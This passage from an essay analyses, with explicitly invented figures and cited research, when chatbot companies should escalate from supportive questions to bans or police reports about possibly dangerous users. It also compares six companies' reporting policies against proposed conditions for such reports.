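B is smaller than the harm of an attack, because some dangerous people would never attack and some attacks would happen anyway. Suppose a needless police visit does 1 unit of harm and an attack does 1,000. Suppose also that one dangerous user in ten would attack, and that a visit stops one in five of those attacks. Each visit to a dangerous user then prevents 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20 units of harm on average. The visit may also do that user 1 unit of harm, which would leave B at 19 and put the threshold at 1/20, or 5%.

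If police visits stop only one attack in 50, B falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 50%. If they stop fewer than one in 100, even certainty that the user was dangerous would not justify a visit. Nobody has measured how often police visits prevent attacks.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes a similar discount for how well a treatment works. It also adds a weight for the decision-maker's values, so someone who minds the harm of treatment twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. Two careful people could therefore agree on every fact about a user and still disagree about whether to call the police.

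### A separate threshold for each response

Wynants and colleagues point out that doctors should require a higher probability of disease for surgery than for a scan. Similarly, a company should require a higher probability that a user is dangerous for some responses than for others. The numbers in this table are invented, and one unit is the harm done by asking a harmless user a needless supportive question.

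| Response | Harm if the user is harmless (C) | Benefit if the user is dangerous (B) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive question | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Ban for violence | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Police report | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

If there is a 2% chance that a user is dangerous, the company should ask how they are but not ban or report them. A ban requires the strongest evidence here, even though it does less damage to a harmless user than a police report, because I assumed that it prevents little. A banned user can open another account or go to another chatbot.

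OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to help commit violence. This means staff should act on every violation they find, but they still have to decide how sure they must be before they call something a violation.

Even a supportive message can do some harm. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told someone in the middle of a guided trauma exercise to contact a crisis service if they felt unsafe. The language model that graded the reply flagged it as potentially disruptive to the therapy, although the paper warns against relying on a single such grader. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of chatbots for people who care for relatives, treats referring users to a crisis line when they are only venting as an error that erodes trust. If such messages make users stop talking, C for a supportive question is higher than it seems.

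A company that is unsure whether a user is dangerous can look for more information before deciding whether to act. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the higher one, and let a test result decide if it is in between. For a chatbot company, the test could be reading the rest of the conversation or asking the user what they meant.

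People who may be flagged by an alert have reason to want to be asked about it before anyone acts. In interviews for *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, some participants feared that an automatic warning would lead clinicians to hospitalise them by force or raise their medication. One said that clinicians "need to speak to the individual."

Therapists disagree about whether to explore a threat with the patient before breaking confidentiality. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* describes one view that they should, and another that any delay could be devastating when a life is at risk. In the South Korean case, eight days passed between the man's message to Claude and the police visit, which was enough time to ask him about it. But asking could have warned a real bomber to hide the explosives.

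### Why the borderline case matters more than the average

In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the first human review left 72 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. If each came from a different user and the company reported them all, the gain would be 72B − 1,000C, which is positive only if B is more than about 14 times C.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows the general result that acting on a flagged group beats doing nothing exactly when the group's precision is above the threshold. Here precision is 6.7%, which equals the threshold, C / (B + C), when B is 13.9 times C.

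But the company doesn't have to treat all 1,072 users alike. This table divides them by the strength of the evidence, again with invented numbers.

| Evidence | Dangerous | Harmless | Chance of danger | Gain from reporting if B = 20C | Gain if B = 10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 60 | 40% | +740C | +340C |
| Mixed | 20 | 240 | 7.7% | +160C | −40C |
| Weak | 12 | 700 | 1.7% | −460C | −580C |
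| All users | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% | +440C | −280C |

If B is 20 times C, reporting everyone does more good than harm, and a company could defend the policy by its average result. But that average includes 712 users against whom the evidence is weak, and reporting them does more harm than good. The company would do twice as much good by leaving them out.

Relying on the average can also lead a company to report too few users. If B is 10 times C, reporting everyone does more harm than good. But a company that reported nobody for that reason would miss 40 dangerous users whom it could have reported while making only 60 false accusations.

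To set its threshold well, a company should therefore look at the least worrying user it would still report. If that user's chance of being dangerous is below the threshold, the company is reporting too many people, however high its overall precision. Hoessly gives a matching test for the users the company doesn't report, whose average chance of being dangerous should be below the threshold.

### If dangerous users stop confiding

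So far the calculation assumes that users keep writing the same things whatever the company does. The evidence that fear of being reported makes people say less is indirect, so any figure for the size of this effect is a guess. Suppose 20% of dangerous users stop mentioning their plans, while harmless users don't change what they write.

Of the 100 dangerous conversations, 80 remain. The detector finds 72 of those, and the reviewers uphold about 58, down from 72 before. There are still about 1,000 false flags, so precision falls from 6.7% to 5.4%, and reporting everyone is worthwhile only if B is more than about 17 times C. The company now misses 42 dangerous people, up from 28.

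Silence matters even more when a company considers reporting more people. A company that now reports only users against whom the evidence is strong might plan to add those against whom it is mixed. That would add 20 correct reports and 240 false ones, or 12 false reports for each correct one. But if the change causes 20% of dangerous users to go silent, correct reports rise only from 40 to 48, while false reports still rise by 240. That is 30 extra false reports for each extra correct one, and if B is 20 times C, the change does more harm than good. If more than a third of dangerous users went silent, the company would catch fewer of them than under the stricter policy.

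*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2011) argues that, to do the most good, the law should set the strength of evidence courts require by weighing how much harm the requirement deters against how much harmless conduct it discourages. The usual standards, such as requiring a claim to be more likely true than false, rest on almost entirely different considerations. By the same reasoning, the right threshold for acting against a chatbot user depends partly on how millions of other users will react to it.

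Users can also react to a company's threshold for acting without knowing what it is. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an AI therapist that can alert others when a patient seems dangerous. If it does so too readily, it breaks confidentiality unnecessarily, and if it does so too rarely, it fails to warn people whom a human therapist might have protected. Because its behaviour can be unpredictable, patients may also find it hard to tell how readily it will alert others, and so may say less than they would to a person.

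This is a philosophical argument, not a measurement, but it suggests that publishing a threshold could do some good even if the threshold doesn't change. People who are venting could learn that they are well below it, but someone planning an attack could also learn what to leave out of their messages.

### Whether anyone can add up these harms

A critic may object that a murder, a night in a cell and a teenager's secret can't be measured in the same unit. Register and colleagues list eight things that privacy protects, including people's control over their lives, their relationships and how they see themselves. A false report can damage several of these at once, in ways a single number for C would hide.

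A company can't avoid this difficulty by refusing to use numbers. If it reports people at a 10% chance of danger but not at 5%, it is acting as if B were between 9 and 19 times C. Wynants and colleagues recommend making such judgments explicit by asking for the highest and lowest number of false alarms that people would accept to find one true case. If reasonable answers ranged from 5 to 50, the threshold would lie between about 2% and 17%. The company could then confidently report a user with a 40% chance of danger and leave alone one with a 1% chance, but it would still have to argue about users between about 2% and 17%.

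A deeper objection is that punishing innocent people wrongs them, even when others benefit more than they suffer. Suppose a judge could prevent several murders by jailing all 1,072 users in the example. This might do more good than harm, but most of us would still think it wrong to jail 1,000 people who had done nothing. The decision rule doesn't account for this, because it lets enough benefit to others outweigh a harmless person's suffering.

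This objection is strongest against responses that work as punishments, such as a permanent ban for violence or an arrest for the words alone. It is weaker against a polite police visit, because we already accept that the police may question innocent people on reasonable suspicion. They could hardly investigate crimes otherwise. A possible victim also has a claim to a warning from anyone who knows about a credible threat and could easily pass one on.

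One reasonable compromise is to apply the decision rule only to inquiries and require much stronger evidence for punishments. A company could ask the police to check on a user who has a 15% chance of being dangerous, but it should not call that user a killer or close the account for violence on the same evidence. In practice, inquiries and punishments are hard to separate, because a company that asks for a check can't control whether it ends in an arrest.

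### Eight conditions for a police report

Cheon and colleagues propose conditions for acting instead of a calculation. They start from the principle that a company should use private chats only to answer the user, and must justify any other use. They borrow from three sets of US rules on breaking confidentiality: the medical privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for therapists.

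Under the paper's standard, a company can't justify a report unless it meets every "required" condition. It can skip a "presumptive" condition only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. A "recommended" condition protects users further but isn't essential. The last column gives the findings from the six companies' 27 documents.

| Condition | Strength | Findings |
|---|---|---|
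| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits reports to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits reports to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| A person decides from facts in the chat, using published factors | Required | Only OpenAI says people decide; no company publishes the factors |
| Police hear only of risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI makes this distinction |
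| The company sends only necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| The state separately controls use of the chat as grounds for punishment | Recommended | Not assessed, because it concerns the state |
| Notice of the rules in advance, and of the report afterwards | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI describes both its criteria and its procedure; no company promises notice afterwards |

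All three sets of rules require serious harm, so Cheon and colleagues make it essential. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim. All three also require some form of urgency, but Cheon and colleagues allow an exception because a strict rule would miss someone who has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't chosen a date. A person at the company would have to confirm that the user intends to attack and could realistically do it.

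They add human review and published factors themselves, on the grounds that software can err and an arrest is hard to reverse. For self-harm they prefer crisis support, partly to avoid deterring people from seeking help.

The condition on the state applies after the danger has passed. The police might receive a chat to prevent an attack, and prosecutors might then use it to punish the user for writing it. Cheon and colleagues want that second use to require a judge's separate approval, much as US law restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients. Prosecutors could still use the chat as evidence of another crime in the ordinary way.

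Under these conditions, a company should not report an angry user who writes "I want to kill them" without mentioning any means, time or preparation. It should report a user who writes that he has a knife and will hurt a particular person tonight. If a user plans to kill his family and then himself, the company should tell the police only about the plan to kill his family.

OpenAI does best in the table, but only if its narrow safety notice takes precedence over its broader privacy policy. Cheon and colleagues first applied the broader policy, then decided the more specific notice should take precedence and judged the affected items again. If the privacy policy takes precedence, no company limits its reports to serious or imminent harm. The three evaluators, who all co-wrote the study, agreed on 41 of 48 final judgments, which shows consistency but not that they chose the right conditions.

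Anthropic left itself especially wide discretion. In its consumer terms, it reserves the right to report users to the police "at our sole discretion," and its privacy policy covers serious harm to property as well as to people. Anthropic may be far more careful in practice, but a user can't tell from these documents.

The conditions overlap with the decision rule. Serious harm raises B, and an imminent threat to a known target makes it more likely that the danger is real and that the police can prevent it. But Cheon and colleagues didn't test how many errors their conditions would prevent. The South Korean man's message named a target and a method, so it might have met most of the conditions even though he was apparently joking. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats might not have met them, since nobody has shown publicly that the chats revealed a target or concrete preparations.

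### What each safeguard would do to errors

Human review removes more false accusations than any other step. Without any review, the company in the example would report 90 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. The first review loses 18 correct reports but spares about 99,000 harmless people, so it is worthwhile unless B is more than 5,500 times C. The later investigation cuts false reports from 1,000 to 50 and correct ones from 72 to about 58, so it is worthwhile unless B is more than about 66 times C. Someone who thinks police visits are very effective and do very little harm could therefore reasonably want to skip the investigation.

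Requiring an identifiable target would filter out much vague anger. If 60 of the 72 dangerous users and 300 of the 1,000 harmless ones named a target, the share of reported users who were dangerous would rise from 6.7% to about 17%, but the company would miss 12 more dangerous users. It would still report many people who were joking or venting, because they tend to name a brother, a boss or a former partner. The requirement would work better if reviewers also checked whether the target exists, which could clear some novelists.

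Sending the police less information can reduce the harm to each person a company wrongly reports, though it doesn't change how many people are wrongly reported. Cheon and colleagues propose sending relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify the user, and requiring a legal process if the police want more. The excerpts have to include whatever makes the threat look less serious. Sending only one alarming sentence protects the user's other secrets, but it also keeps the police from seeing any jokes around it. In the San Francisco case, the police reportedly had no transcript.

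If a company tells a user that it has reported them, the user can correct the record before the same suspicion leads to another accusation, though this can't prevent the first. Cheon and colleagues would have companies wait until the danger has passed before notifying the user, and withhold notice where it could obstruct an investigation or increase the risk. Five of the six companies already have a policy of telling users, with some exceptions, when a government requests their data. A user could therefore hear about a police request but never learn that the company had contacted the police first.

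OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, announced in May 2026, lets ChatGPT alert a person the user has chosen if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. According to Cheon and colleagues, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may contact that person, a trained person reviews every alert, and the contact receives no chat details. Warning a user before reporting them to the police would be riskier, because it could prompt an attacker to act sooner.

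Appeals shorten the harm of a wrongful ban, but they also let some dangerous people back in. They do much less for someone the company has already reported to the police, since restoring an account doesn't withdraw the accusation. A company that accepts an appeal after a report should tell the police what it got wrong. This would take little effort, and it could matter if the person's name came up again.

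Published error counts would help a company check whether its threshold is right. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse images in the first half of 2026. Neither count shows how many reports were correct. For violence referrals, the company would also need to publish what the police found, separating cases with strong evidence from cases with weak evidence, because a good average could hide hundreds of needless reports. It should also count the attackers it had flagged but not reported, or it could improve its record by reporting fewer people.
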